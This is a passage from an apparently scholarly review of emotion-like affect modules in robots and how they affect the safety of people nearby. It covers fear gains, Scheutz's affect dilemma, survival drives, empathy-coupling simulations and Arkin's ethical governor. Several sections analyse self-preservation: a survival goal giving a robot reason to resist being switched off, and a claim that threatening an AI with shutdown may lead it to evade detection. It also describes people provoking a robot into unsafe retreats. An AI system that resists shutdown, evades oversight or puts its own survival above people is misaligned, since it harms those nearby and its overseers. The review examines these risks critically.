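If the owner leads the dog away during that time, retreating loses most of its value and the leftover fear has little to multiply. The leftover fear becomes dangerous at the next event. Suppose somebody drops a tray, the appraisal step rates the noise at 0.2, and the two actions have the same values and risks as before. In a calm robot, the noise raises fear to 0.1 and the gain g to 1.2, so the robot stops. If fear has only fallen to 0.3, g is about 1.6 and the robot retreats past the person.

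Interrupts of the kind Simon described cause a different timing problem, because they could break off a safety check. Suppose the risk check takes 0.3 seconds and each bark restarts the robot's decision process. If the dog barks every 0.2 seconds, the check never finishes. The robot's next action then depends on a default unrelated to emotion. The robot retreats if its motors carry out any command that the check has not rejected, and stands still if they wait for approval.

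### When standing still is the harmful choice

Stopping carried no risk in the hallway only because the person was steady. Suppose instead that the person trips over the dog and reaches for the robot's handle. Moving closer has a self-protection value of 0.1, since a falling person could topple the robot, and leaves a 0.1 risk of injury. Staying put has a value of 0.9 and leaves a 0.5 risk. When the robot is calm, moving closer scores −0.4 and staying put scores −1.6, so it moves closer. Once g exceeds 2.5, it stays put and the person probably gets no support.

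The hard limit doesn't help here because both actions exceed 0.05, so the outcome depends on what the software does when no action is acceptable. Many checks would also count only the harm that the robot's own movement might cause. They would assign zero risk to staying put and reject moving closer, even in a calm robot, so the rule that stopped the dangerous retreat would prevent the rescue. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraint has the same limitation.

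### People who provoke the robot

Some people will deliberately frighten or overload a robot. The abstract of *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* opens with the destruction of HitchBOT, a robot known for its cute appearance. *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* lists withstanding "rough" use as the first prerequisite, and not tipping over as another. Designers of such robots therefore can't assume that provocation is unlikely.

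With the settings above, one lunge every 14 seconds would keep g above 1.25. Anyone who noticed that the robot backs away when startled, even a child who discovered this by accident, could drive it towards another person without technical skill or access to its software.

Overload can also lead an affect module to override the protection of people. Scheutz's *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* describes an imaginary "affective" operating system whose well-being consists in serving every user without delay. It gets "stressed out" when too many users demand jobs, and responds by stopping low-priority work and refusing new connections. It may also get "depressed" and never recover. A care robot designed this way could be so busy with trivial requests that it turned away a resident who had fallen. Scheutz concedes that ordinary operating systems behave in much the same way, so a robot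 could have this weakness without anything that deserves to be called emotion.

### Scheutz's affect dilemma

Leaving affect out would be the simplest way to avoid these problems, but Scheutz argues that it would also harm people. They expect a robot that moves and talks to be sensitive to their feelings, and they take a blank response for indifference. In one of Scheutz's examples, an elderly woman shows pain while a robot helps her out of bed. The robot can do the job without showing empathy, but she may conclude that it doesn't care.

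People can become attached to a robot that fakes emotion even though it has no attachment to them, and the robot could exploit this. Genuine affect would make the bond mutual, but it would also give the robot the potential to suffer. Scheutz uses the term "affect dilemma" for having moral reasons both to build affective robots and not to build them, and concludes that building them is the lesser evil.

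This argument concerns emotional harm, but the harm in the hallway is physical, and a robot that comforts people well could still knock one over. The argument mainly supports recognising and expressing emotion, which need not influence the motors. Scheutz suggests that a robot without emotions would have difficulty expressing them at the right moments. If so, a robot that comforts people well would need internal affective states, but designers could still keep those states from raising the value of a retreat.

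Scheutz also applies the argument from limited time and computing power to ethical decisions. Rules can be quick, but they cover only what the designers foresaw. If some of a robot's affective ratings are social, as in empathy, ethically acceptable behaviour might follow as a by-product. Negative affect could also keep a robot from doing wrong if its designers linked that state to the right corrective action.

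Scheutz nevertheless says that affect is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ethical decisions. A robot could make them by reasoning alone, and an affective robot might have individual emotions that conflict with its social ones, or something like a mood disorder. The hallway case is such a conflict, between fear for the robot and concern for the person. Speed does not make affect better than a rule here, because "stop if a person is within half a metre" is fast too. Affect would have to show its benefit in situations that no rule anticipates, but nobody has checked whether its ratings are right in those situations.

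### Emotions that nobody designed

Designers may not be able to leave affect out completely. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) traces emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. Something that fulfils or violates one motive can disturb the processes that other motives have started. In a 1990 message, Sloman agreed that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world, and said that the 1981 paper had argued to this effect.

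Scheutz makes the same point with two computer faults, thrashing and deadlock. In thrashing, a computer that runs short of memory may spend its time moving data to and from the disk. In a deadlock, programs wait for each other indefinitely. The memory system makes thrashing possible and parallel programs make deadlock possible, though nobody designs a computer to do either. Scheutz suggests that guilt or infatuation could arise in the same way in a machine complex enough to monitor its own reasoning. These emotions keep interrupting deliberation, and some amount to a partial loss of control over the processes that monitor it. Scheutz concludes that a robot like Commander Data in *Star Trek*, with all the components of human thought but no capacity for such emotions, is impossible.

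The analogy doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because thrashing is evidence only that complex systems enter states nobody planned, not that those states would resemble guilt. Even so, any state that repeatedly interrupts the risk check is dangerous, whether or not it resembles guilt.

Unplanned states would also be harder to control than an affect module. Scheutz compares two robots that follow walls. The first has a component for wall following. The second has one component that drives forward and another that turns away from obstacles, and it follows walls only because the two interact. An engineer who wants a light to come on during wall following can easily add it to the first robot, but in the second must first work out which combination of activity counts as wall following.

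The same applies to fear. Engineers can record, cap or reset a variable that represents fear, but they can't do this with a pattern they have not yet identified. This is a safety argument for building an explicit affect module, and Scheutz notes that such a module could warn an operator when the robot is entering an undesirable state. Monitoring might also help with emergent states. An operating system can measure how much time it spends moving data and suspend programs until it recovers, and a robot could similarly count how often something interrupts its safety check.

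### The case against emotions that affect reasoning

Brey, in *Should Robots be Equipped with Emotions?*, distinguishes four abilities: recognising emotions, reasoning about them, having emotions that affect the robot's own reasoning, and expressing emotions in behaviour. Brey regards the first two as mostly beneficial and the last two as more controversial. Some members of the public want only the first two. *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* found this preference in seven responses (8.3 per cent). One respondent asked for a robot that understands emotions but does "not have feelings or any personal desires".

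The computer scientist John McCarthy opposed robot emotions more firmly. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) held that robots would need many but not all features of human consciousness. In a section titled "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions", reproduced on the blog Technosexualities (2011), he argued that human emotional and motivational structure is probably much further from what designers want than human consciousness is from robot consciousness. Duffy (2008), in *Fundamental Issues in Affective Intelligent Social Machines*, quotes a further reason. If robots looked sad, bored or angry, people would react to them as persons, "starting with children", and human society is complicated enough already.

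Duffy also quotes the opposite view from Donald Norman, who wants a robot to get frustrated so that it gives up on a hopeless attempt, fear heights so that it doesn't fall down the stairs, and get tired so that it saves its battery. Norman and colleagues then ask why designers shouldn't simply program the robot to protect itself. Duffy replies that such "emotions" are control mechanisms and only analogous to human feelings.

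This reply weakens both sides of the argument. The gain g has the same effect in the hallway whether its designers call it fear or "threat priority", so a robot without anything like an emotion can still drive past the person. McCarthy's objection still gives designers a reason not to copy human fear in full. They can leave out its slow fading and narrowed attention, even though these may have served animals well.

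Duffy asks whether artificial emotion at every level of a machine would undermine the clear and predictable behaviour that users want, since emotion can confuse people as well as help them decide when information is overwhelming or incomplete. Engineers also depend on this predictability when they test a safety check, because a result obtained while the robot is simulating calm may not hold when it is simulating fear.

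### Pessoa and emotion throughout the architecture

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa takes almost the opposite position. In an essay excerpted at length in MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017), Pessoa argues that adding an emotion module to a robot is not enough, because emotion in the brain is interlocked with perception, cognition, motivation and action. In an intelligent robot, emotional and motivational variables should therefore influence every component, and every component should influence them, which makes the architecture "strongly non-modular". Pessoa even rejects as too limited the idea that emotion is a bias that gives some options an extra boost, which is roughly what g does. In *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, Pessoa adds that emotion helps to determine the personal significance of objects and actions, and doubts that true intelligence can exist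 without it. *Modeling emotion for human-like behavior in future intelligent robots* (2020) also describes emotion as inseparable from cognition.

If every component includes the safety check, this proposal builds the indirect route into the robot, because the component that estimates the risk to the person would take fear as an input. Integration would not necessarily make the estimate worse, since Pessoa also wants emotion to help weigh downsides, and a robot might pay closer attention to a person because it had learned that people matter. But engineers could no longer show that the estimate was independent of the robot's fear, and the hard limit was useful because of that independence.

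Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* (2018) questions whether robots need emotion at all. Pessoa mentions robots on a Mars mission that have to plan alternative routes and choose between priorities, but *Getting Emotional* finds no reason why this requires emotion. It also doubts Pessoa's other example, a car that breaks down in the desert, where urgency would push a person towards a quick fix while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. A planner that includes the time left before the water runs out could reach the quick fix without emotion.

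A compromise is possible because Pessoa's thesis is about intelligence, and a component that measures the distance to the nearest person and stops the motors doesn't have to be intelligent. Designers could integrate emotion with perception and planning as fully as Pessoa wishes and still put a simple check between the planner and the motors, with sensors that the affective system cannot redirect. This departs from Pessoa's principle that emotion should influence every component, but it keeps the integration in the components that require intelligence.

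### A stake in its own survival

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) argues that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should hold "its own meta-goal of self-preservation", as living organisms do. This goes further than adding fear to a robot with some other purpose. The machine would regulate its internal condition and have a soft body with sensors, so that damage would matter to it. Man and Damasio expect this to produce something equivalent to feeling, and with it better performance across a range of environments. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their reasoning that a robot concerned with its own survival might find creative solutions to problems no programmer had foreseen, and would discover its basic goals and values for itself.

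Such a robot might put its own survival ahead of a person's safety when the two conflict. *Science News* notes that Asimov's laws put self-protection last and suggests that people might need some protection from self-protecting robots. Any robot with a task has some reason to preserve itself, because a broken robot cannot finish the job, but that reason disappears when the task is over or someone cancels it. A survival goal remains, and it gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off as well as to flee from the dog. In the scoring formula, this goal would raise the value of many actions at once. A robot that discovers its own values might also assign them in ways its designers never see.

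Man and Damasio accept that stories about robots often end badly for the people who made them. They believe this danger is avoidable if the robot can also know the feelings of others. According to *Science News*, they propose replacing Asimov's rules with two of their own, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Protecting people depends entirely on the second rule. They contend that an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically, which *Science News* calls perhaps a bit optimistic.

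### Artificial empathy

Christov-Moore and colleagues developed this idea in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that current work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions or act out sympathy but neglects affect. In their view, a machine that understands suffering without being moved by it resembles a sociopath, so they want robots that are fully empathic and themselves vulnerable. Damasio explains in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that such a robot must plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

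In the same article, the psychologist Jonas Kaplan gives the main argument for this approach, which is that nobody can predict and guard every decision of a flexible machine, because a machine that can do useful things its designers didn't anticipate can also do harmful ones. According to the article, threatening an AI with shutdown may only encourage it to evade detection, and somebody may reach a large robot's switch too late. Kaplan's argument is a reason not to rely on rules alone, but it leaves room for some. A hard limit could exclude the retreat in the hallway while empathy guided the choices that the limit leaves open. The remark about shutdown is awkward for the proposal, because a machine that cares about its survival has more to lose from being switched off.

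Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a small version of the idea in simulation. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to a Partner that cannot act. Each agent's energy falls from high to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the run ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row. A Possessor that cared only about its own energy rarely passed any food, and being able to observe the Partner's energy made little difference. Sharing appeared when the Partner's homeostatic drive became part of the Possessor's own:

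D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

With this coupling alone, the Possessor passed food often but indiscriminately. When it could also observe the Partner, it was more likely to pass food when the Partner needed it. Coupling also led agents to help others when they could move around. In one run, an agent fetched food for another that had run out of energy and could no longer move.

The equation supports the claim that observing a need is not enough, at least for agents that pursue only their own drive. It also makes the other party's welfare a soft term, which the agent's own drive can outweigh. If fear or hunger doubled the weight of the Possessor's own drive, the Partner would have to gain more than four times what the Possessor lost before sharing was worthwhile. This is another case of the direct route, and it occurs within the mechanism that Man and Damasio rely on to protect people.

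Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, calculated how much weight an agent must give its partner's distress before it passes on food in a similar food-sharing task. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent passes the food on only when the weight is above about 0.91, which means the partner's distress must count almost as much as the agent's own. Below that, the agent eats the food itself, even though its partner has little more than a third of its energy.

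Sanyal also tried a longer task in which the agent had to fetch the food and carry it down a corridor. When energy costs were low, the agent helped at every tested weight from 0.25 upwards. At medium and high costs it never helped, even at a weight of 1, and the partner went without food. Sanyal changed several costs and the energy gained from food together, and the agent had limited time, so the experiment does not show whether the agent chose not to help or could not help in time.

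Empathy is also vulnerable to the indirect route. When Sanyal fed the agent a false reading of its partner's energy, it stopped helping altogether. A robot among people would have no direct reading of their condition and would have to infer it from what it could see. Each of Yoshida and Man's agents learns to infer its own energy from its outward expression, then applies the same decoder to its partner. In one version of the corridor task, pairs survived for an average of 2,812 steps with a trained decoder and 1,182 with an untrained one.

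Yoshida and Man state that this method assumes both agents express internal states in the same way, like animals of one species. Robots and people do not, so a robot that has learned how its own battery level affects its display has not learned what a grimace means. Designers could train it on human faces instead, but then its empathy would be only as reliable as its emotion recognition.

Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, considers the difference between human emotion and artificial affect insurmountable. He argues that human emotions evolved with human bodies and reproduction, so artificial affect is "affect in name only" and robots cannot truly empathise. This objection is less damaging for action selection, because the simulated agents shared food without truly feeling anything. Moss's example of a child at play raises a more serious problem. A robot that watches for falls tells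 the running child to stop, whereas a mother also considers that running is fun and makes the child stronger. The coupling term needs a single number for how the child is doing, but running increases both the risk of a fall and the child's enjoyment.

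## Experiments with simulated and physical robots

Researchers usually test an affect module by running the same robot with and without it and comparing the results. Most of these comparisons date from 2003 to 2018, and most took place in simulation. They mainly measured how well the robot served its own needs. Some also counted collisions, but only with walls or other robots, not with people.

### Staying charged and staying alive

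*Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task* (Gadanho, 2003) gives a simulated robot a task in which recharging conflicts with avoiding collisions. The robot, a small two-wheeled Khepera, moves through a maze with lights in two opposite corners. To get energy, it must bump into a light and then quickly turn around, because the light releases energy only briefly and the robot absorbs it through its rear sensors. A light runs out after a few uses and recovers slowly, so the robot has to travel between the two. It can choose among three ready-made behaviours: avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls. All of them sometimes fail, and wall following can leave the robot stuck against a wall.

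The controller, ALEC (Asynchronous Learning by Emotion and Cognition), has two learning systems. The emotion system monitors three homeostatic variables: energy, "welfare" (which falls in a collision) and activity (which falls when the robot stands still). It combines them into a well-being score that serves as the reward, and neural networks learn which behaviour raises this score in the long run. The emotion system also makes the robot reconsider its behaviour whenever one of the variables changes significantly or is about to. The cognitive system collects explicit rules, such as "avoid obstacles if welfare is low and there are many obstacles nearby". A matching rule adds 1 to the estimated value of the behaviour it favours.

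Gadanho ran each controller 100 times for three million steps. These are the averages over the last 500,000 steps:

| Controller | Energy level (0 to 1) | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems learning | 0.69 | 0.74% |
| Emotion system only | 0.61 | 1.21% |
| Cognitive system only | 0.48 | 0.83% |
| No learning | 0.25 | 1.20% |
| Random behaviour | 0.02 | 3.74% |

Learning in the emotion system alone more than doubled the robot's energy level but did not reduce its collisions. Collision rates were lower only with the cognitive rules, and even then the confidence intervals overlap. Some collisions are unavoidable because the robot has to hit the lights.

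In further runs with the emotion system alone, Gadanho removed one variable at a time from the three in the reward, none of which represents people. Without welfare, the variable for collisions, the robot collided in 2.89 per cent of steps, more than twice the rate with all three variables, and its energy level hardly changed. Without energy, it collided in only 0.30 per cent of steps, about three-quarters less often than with all three, but its battery was almost empty.

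In the reward formula, a low battery can also mask the effect of a collision. Part of the well-being score depends only on the robot's worst current problem, after weighting. In this part, a collision counts for at most 0.6 and an empty battery for 1. The energy problem equals (0.9 − charge) / 0.9, which exceeds 0.6 once the charge is below 36 per cent. Below that level, a collision does not worsen this part of the score as long as the charge keeps falling.

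ALEC normally adds a one-off penalty when a collision begins. Gadanho also tried a version without such one-off terms, in which a collision on a low battery could bring no penalty from the emotion system. This version collided in only 0.55 per cent of steps, perhaps because its charge averaged 69 per cent and seldom fell that low. The low overall collision rate is therefore weak evidence of how the robot behaves when it is nearly out of power.

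Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, compared simulated agents with and without an anger state. The agents search for food and water among competitors. When an agent of the angry type comes into contact with another agent, its anger increases, and the angrier it is, the more likely it is to fight. Scheutz varied the agents' attraction to water and to other agents, ran the simulation 40 times and counted the survivors after 10,000 cycles.

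The angry agents achieved the best result at one combination of settings. The difference had a p-value below 0.09, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but Scheutz called it marginally significant and concluded that anger was useful for survival in such environments. That conclusion is too strong, because the best result among many settings can easily be the best by chance. The measure also leaves out the harm to the loser of a fight, and if the fight removes a competitor for food, that harm may improve the winner's score.

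Scheutz has given inconsistent accounts of whether anger tends to evolve. The 2004 paper cites earlier simulations as evidence that both fear and aggression are likely to evolve, but Scheutz later described the same work as favouring fear-like states and not anger-like ones.

The most successful agents in this line of research used a tally of their past wins and losses to decide who should get contested food. More of them survived than agents of any other type, including those with anxious or aggressive dispositions. Scheutz also found that groups did better when agents displayed their fear honestly and others took it into account. All the honest strategies did worse once some agents could misrepresent what they were about to do.

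### Crowds of robots

The closest thing to a safety measure comes from Guzzi, Giusti and colleagues (2018), in *A Model of Artificial Emotions for Behavior-Modulation and Implicit Coordination*, who counted collisions in simulated groups of up to 100 small wheeled robots. They gave each robot four emotions:

- Fear grows when the robot has little free space or many frustrated neighbours. It slows the robot and widens its field of view.
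- Frustration grows when the robot makes slow progress. A frustrated robot temporarily ignores its target and heads for open space.
- Confusion grows when the robot turns more than its route should require, which may mean that a sensor is faulty. It also slows the robot.
- Urgency grows as the robot uses up the time allowed for its journey. It makes the robot brake later and leave less room for others.

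The robots can also display their strongest emotion, for example with a coloured light, so that their neighbours can respond to it. Guzzi and colleagues compared robots without emotions, robots with private emotions and robots that shared them, using 25 random starting arrangements. They measured efficiency as the number of targets the robots reached, divided by the number they could have reached by driving in unobstructed straight lines.

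In the most crowded task, the robots start on a circle and swap places with the robot opposite, so they all meet in the middle. Without emotions, efficiency dropped sharply above 30 robots because they jammed, whereas even 100 robots with emotions never got permanently stuck. Sharing emotions also greatly reduced collisions, because robots that saw frustrated neighbours became fearful and slowed down before a jam formed.

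Guzzi and colleagues linked fear to their robots' speed and field of view rather than to the value of escaping. As a result, fear made these robots safer, which it did not do for the home robot in the hallway.

In one task, robots travelled back and forth across a busy junction, and some of them had time-critical jobs. With 50 robots, urgency made the ones with time-critical jobs 36 per cent more efficient, or 54 per cent when the other robots could see their urgency and make way.

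They gained this speed partly by being less cautious. A calm robot starts braking half a second from a collision, and an urgent one a tenth of a second away. At the normal speed of 0.3 metres per second, this cuts the distance at which braking begins from 15 centimetres to 3. The braking threshold falls to this minimum when urgency is only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Full urgency also halves the field of view from 90 to 45 degrees.

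Guzzi and colleagues argue that navigation remains safe as long as at least one of two robots on a collision course has a large enough field of view. They compare the neighbours of an urgent robot to drivers who hear a siren. But a distracted person might not notice the robot's light, and two urgent robots could each rely on the other to look out. The paper reports collisions for the circle task but only efficiency for the junction task, so it does not show how often robots collided when some were deliberately made less careful.

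The results with faulty sensors were more mixed. Guzzi and colleagues added errors to the sensors of three robots in a group of 13. Without emotions, the group lost up to 15 per cent of its efficiency. With shared emotions, it lost at most 6 per cent, because neighbours gave their sensor data to confused robots. When the robots had emotions but did not share them, the group did slightly worse than it did without emotions, because healthy robots took overly long detours around confused ones.

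Other multi-robot experiments examine the space a robot tries to keep around itself. In *Emotional modulation of peripersonal space impacts the way robots interact*, a robot's emotional state changes the area it perceives as secure and within reach, and this perception directly controls its movements. Aggressive or fearful behaviour emerged when several robots had to share one resource. If the home robot used such a flexible boundary for its half-metre rule, an emotional state could bring it closer to the person on the floor without technically breaking the rule.

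Gil, Puerto Cuadros and colleagues (2021) connect emotion to cooperation in *Analysis of the emotions in a multi-robot system in emergent contexts*. Each robot's emotion depends on how well it has satisfied its basic needs, and its decisions become more individualistic as the emotion becomes more negative. A household robot of this type might be least considerate when its battery is low, even without a rule that puts its own needs first.

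### Learning what to fear

Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2014), in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, carried out one of the few comparisons on a physical robot. They used Maggie, a wheeled social robot that can detect touch and process speech. During the experiment, Maggie operated in a laboratory with a music player, a charger and two regular visitors, Perico and Alvaro. Perico always stroked or complimented the robot. Alvaro usually did the same, but occasionally hit or insulted it.

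Maggie's well-being is 100 minus the sum of its drives, which include a need for energy and a need for company. A friendly interaction resets the need for company to zero, and a blow or an insult adds ten points to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would not teach Maggie to avoid Alvaro, because his visits are good for it on average. Maggie therefore also keeps a worst-case record, as in the earlier design by Salichs and Malfaz:

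Q(worst) ← min(Q(worst), r + γV(worst))

Here r is the change in well-being, γ is the discount factor, and V(worst) is the highest of the remembered worst-case values for the next situation. If Q(worst) falls below −10, Maggie classifies the situation as dangerous and its fear jumps from 0 to 19.9. Fear then outranks the desire for company, which can reach at most 19.8 when somebody is nearby, and only a very low battery can outrank fear.

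The robot Maggie's learning phase lasted about 700 actions, or more than seven hours spread over a couple of days. Alvaro mistreated Maggie in 5 of 37 interactions, and it began to fear him at action 182. It learned to drive to the charger or the music player when he approached, a reaction nobody had programmed. In another session, visitors chased the robot and left when they got bored with its inactivity. Maggie then learned, also without being programmed to, to stay where it was.

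Castro-González and colleagues then stopped the learning and compared the robot's behaviour with and without fear in sessions of about 80 minutes. Without fear, Maggie interacted with Alvaro 23 times, and he mistreated it 6 times. With fear, it never interacted with him and suffered no mistreatment. It also spent 69.5 per cent of the time with a well-being above 85, compared with 65 per cent without fear, and 78 per cent of the time without any pressing need, compared with 72 per cent. Its average well-being was slightly lower with fear, at 86.72 instead of 87.77, partly because the calculation counts fear as a drive.

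Fear clearly protected Maggie from Alvaro, but it also made the robot miss the roughly three-quarters of his visits that were friendly. The experiment compared one session of each kind, so it does not show how much the smaller differences would vary from day to day. The mistreatment counted as harm because the designers made it increase a social need, and the experiment did not measure physical damage to the robot.

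The worst-case record is permanent, so Maggie would go on avoiding Alvaro even if he treated it kindly for a week. Castro-González and colleagues compare this to post-traumatic stress and social phobia, and propose a more flexible mechanism for future work. Such lasting avoidance would be a serious fault in a care robot, because a resident with dementia might hit the robot once and need its help a month later. If Maggie's designers gave it a duty to help, with the same priority as its desire for company, fear would still make the robot leave.

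Maggie's fear depends on who is present. SAFEL (Situation-Aware FEar Learning) also uses what has happened in the previous moments. According to Rizzi Raymundo (2017), one module learns to associate neutral signals with unpleasant events that occur at the same time. Another tracks the order of events, and a third links these patterns to the unpleasant events. When a familiar pattern begins again, the robot receives a warning. For the home robot, an open door followed by barking might predict that the dog is about to rush in.

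SAFEL's developers have tested it on a physical NAO humanoid robot. In one set of these experiments, adjusting the ratio between two settings significantly improved the system's predictions. The thesis also covers a simulated Pioneer 2 robot and a larger case study with a goalkeeper in simulated robot soccer, which compared the quality of SAFEL's predictions and how well the goalkeeper played. The hardware tests support the claim that a robot can learn to anticipate an unpleasant event, but they are not evidence that its response would be safe for people nearby.

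SAFEL is designed to predict threats to the robot itself, but Rizzi, Johnson and colleagues observe that the brains of many social animals also treat disapproval as something unpleasant to learn from. Designers could make a person's cry or protest count as an unpleasant event, so that the robot might learn to avoid the situations that lead up to it. This would not replace a safety rule, because the robot would have to upset or hurt somebody before it learned anything, and it would learn nothing from people who could not protest.

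### Would a simpler mechanism have worked?

These comparisons mostly show that a robot can do better with an additional adaptive mechanism than without one. They rarely show that the mechanism had to resemble an emotion. To show that, researchers would have to compare it with a non-affective mechanism that had the same information.

ALEC offers some indirect evidence. Gadanho's previous controller had an explicit emotional model. ALEC's emotion system replaces that model with the three variables for energy, welfare and activity. On its own, the new system raised the average energy level from 0.54 to 0.61 and reduced collisions from 2.14 to 1.21 per cent of steps. Gadanho still calls it an emotion system because emotions inspired its design, but an engineer could equally describe it as a reward function with an event detector.

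The event detector was essential. Gadanho also tested a version of ALEC that reconsidered its behaviour at fixed intervals instead of in response to events. This version's energy level fell to 0.09, and it collided in 4.36 per cent of steps, more often than the robot that chose at random. The result supports Simon's view that an agent with several goals needs a way to interrupt what it is doing, but it doesn't show that the interruption has to come from an emotion.

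Guzzi and colleagues concede that designers could get similar results with rules written for each problem, but they prefer emotions because these make the design simpler, easier to interpret and reusable. However, a fixed "priority" label would probably have much the same effect as their urgency emotion. They multiply the measure of delay by 100 for robots with time-critical jobs and by 0.25 for all others. Since urgency cannot exceed 1, a robot with a time-critical job is at or near the maximum for almost its whole journey. Fear is harder to replace with a fixed label because it responds to changes in the crowd, although a rule to slow down when space is short would reproduce a large part of it.

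Maggie's fear is either on or off, so a rule such as "avoid anyone whose worst recorded visit scored below −10" would trigger in the same situations. The robot would still have to learn whether running away or keeping still works better, but it could do this by ordinary reinforcement learning once the rule had identified the danger. The useful innovation is that Maggie remembers the worst case as well as the average. Designers could apply this to injuries to people as easily as to blows to the robot.

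The best argument for affect is that it can save computation. Scheutz and colleagues compared simple affective agents with agents that planned their routes to food. Simple planning mechanisms gave no net benefit, especially when the researchers accounted for the computation they required. The comparison is fair for a small agent with little energy to spare, but a home robot's distance check takes little computation anyway.

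### Does protecting the robot protect people?

*Robotic Emotions* describes a "survival drive" that adjusts a robot's movements to influence the likelihood or outcome of events that threaten its existence, such as collisions. A robot that avoids collisions to protect itself will often protect people as well, because if the drive slows the robot near every obstacle, the robot will also slow down near a child.

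However, the collisions that are most dangerous for a robot are not the most dangerous ones for people. A heavy robot can damage itself by hitting a door frame, while hitting a toddler, who is soft and light, may not damage it at all. If the robot learned only from its own damage, it would develop a stronger fear response to door frames than to toddlers. A designer can correct this by adding a separate and much larger penalty for contact with people, but the protection then comes from that penalty and not from the robot's self-preservation.

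The engineers Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin designed an artificial nervous system that gives a robot arm a pain reflex. The arm rates a contact by the damage it could do to the robot and pulls back accordingly. If the arm is pressing somebody's hand against a table, pulling back helps both the person and the robot.

Whether the reflex reacts in time depends on its threshold. If the arm can withstand 200 newtons without damage but a hand starts to suffer injury at 100, a reflex designed only to protect the arm would not react to forces between the two. The threshold for contact with people has to be based on what people can tolerate. The direction in which the arm moves also matters, because an arm that jerks away from one person may hit another standing behind it. A reflex that stops the arm and lets it go slack would avoid this second impact, though the arm might sag onto whatever is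 underneath.

Newer experiments have not closed this gap. Righi (2026) built a robot with eight emotions that change in response to events, personality and mood. When an emotion becomes strong enough, the robot expresses it through movement and sound. Righi evaluated people's perceptions of the robot in a user study. But an affect module used only for expression can still move the motors, and a sudden frightened gesture close to somebody's face is a physical risk. A questionnaire about how lifelike the robot seems would not measure that risk.

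In their food-sharing simulations, Yoshida and Man (2025) and Sanyal (2026) examined the welfare of an agent other than the one making the choice, which is unusual in tests of agents with homeostatic goals. This other agent was also simulated and needed only energy, so the results apply to neglect but not to injury.

Researchers could study the risk of injury without hurting anyone by placing a dummy with force sensors on the floor between a robot and its charger. The robot would pass the dummy many times at different battery levels, both in a calm state and shortly after a stimulus that triggers its fear response. Researchers could record the smallest distance between the robot and the dummy, the robot's speed at that point and the force of any contact. Repeating the test without the affect module, and again with a hard limit on distance, would show how much the module contributed to the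 risk and how much the limit reduced it.

The main difficulty is the number of trials needed. If a robot passes the dummy n times without touching it, and the passes are independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its probability of contact is about 3/n. Thirty clean passes would still be compatible with a contact rate of one in ten. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 passes without contact with a full battery and another 3,000 with a nearly empty one.

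## Designs that limit the affect module with explicit rules

Designers can surround an affect module with explicit rules that it cannot change, instead of tuning the module until it behaves well. The evidence for these designs is mostly demonstrations on scenarios the developers chose. The most detailed example comes from a military project led by the roboticist Ronald Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Its "ethical governor" checks each attack before the robot carries it out, and its "ethical adaptor" keeps a guilt value, which it uses to take weapons away from the robot after unexpected damage.

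### The ethical governor

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the governor as a bolt-on component between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that performs them. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor lets the proposal through, replaces it with an acceptable alternative or blocks it.

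The governor uses a list of prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force in a particular mission. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each entry has a plain-language description and a logical formula. For instance, the formula that protects cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

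The robot may fire only if it passes four checks in this order:

1. It has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation requires the attack.
4. Some combination of weapon, aim and release position keeps the expected civilian damage in proportion to the target's military importance.

Checking for an obligation makes the robot more restrained. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a robot should never kill merely because the rules permit it.

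Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In a scenario loosely based on a real event, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders allowed attacks. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported the reason to the human commander. It would also have blocked a more aggressive controller, because the prohibition is a hard constraint.

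Only the prohibitions are this strict. In another simulated scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack from a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A hard constraint protected the hospital, but the governor weighed harm to the taxi's occupants against the military importance of the target, with a more important target justifying more civilian harm. Military importance works much like the fear gain in the hallway, but it comes from the mission plan, not the robot's own state.

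### What the governor can miss

The governor relies on what the robot perceives, so it cannot correct a false perception, including one that an affect module has distorted. Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can identify targets accurately, but concede that robots could not yet do this in most situations when they wrote. They expected robots to surpass people at it eventually, thanks to faster processing, more sensors and data shared across a network.

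The form of the rules also matters when information is missing. A prohibition takes effect only when its formula is true. If the robot doesn't know that a building is a hospital, the formula that protects hospitals stays false and the attack can go ahead. A home robot with the rule "do not move if a person is within half a metre" has the same weakness when it fails to detect someone. Engineers could reverse the rule to "move only if the next half metre is confirmed clear", so that missing information stops the robot, but it would then also stop whenever a dirty lens prevented that confirmation.

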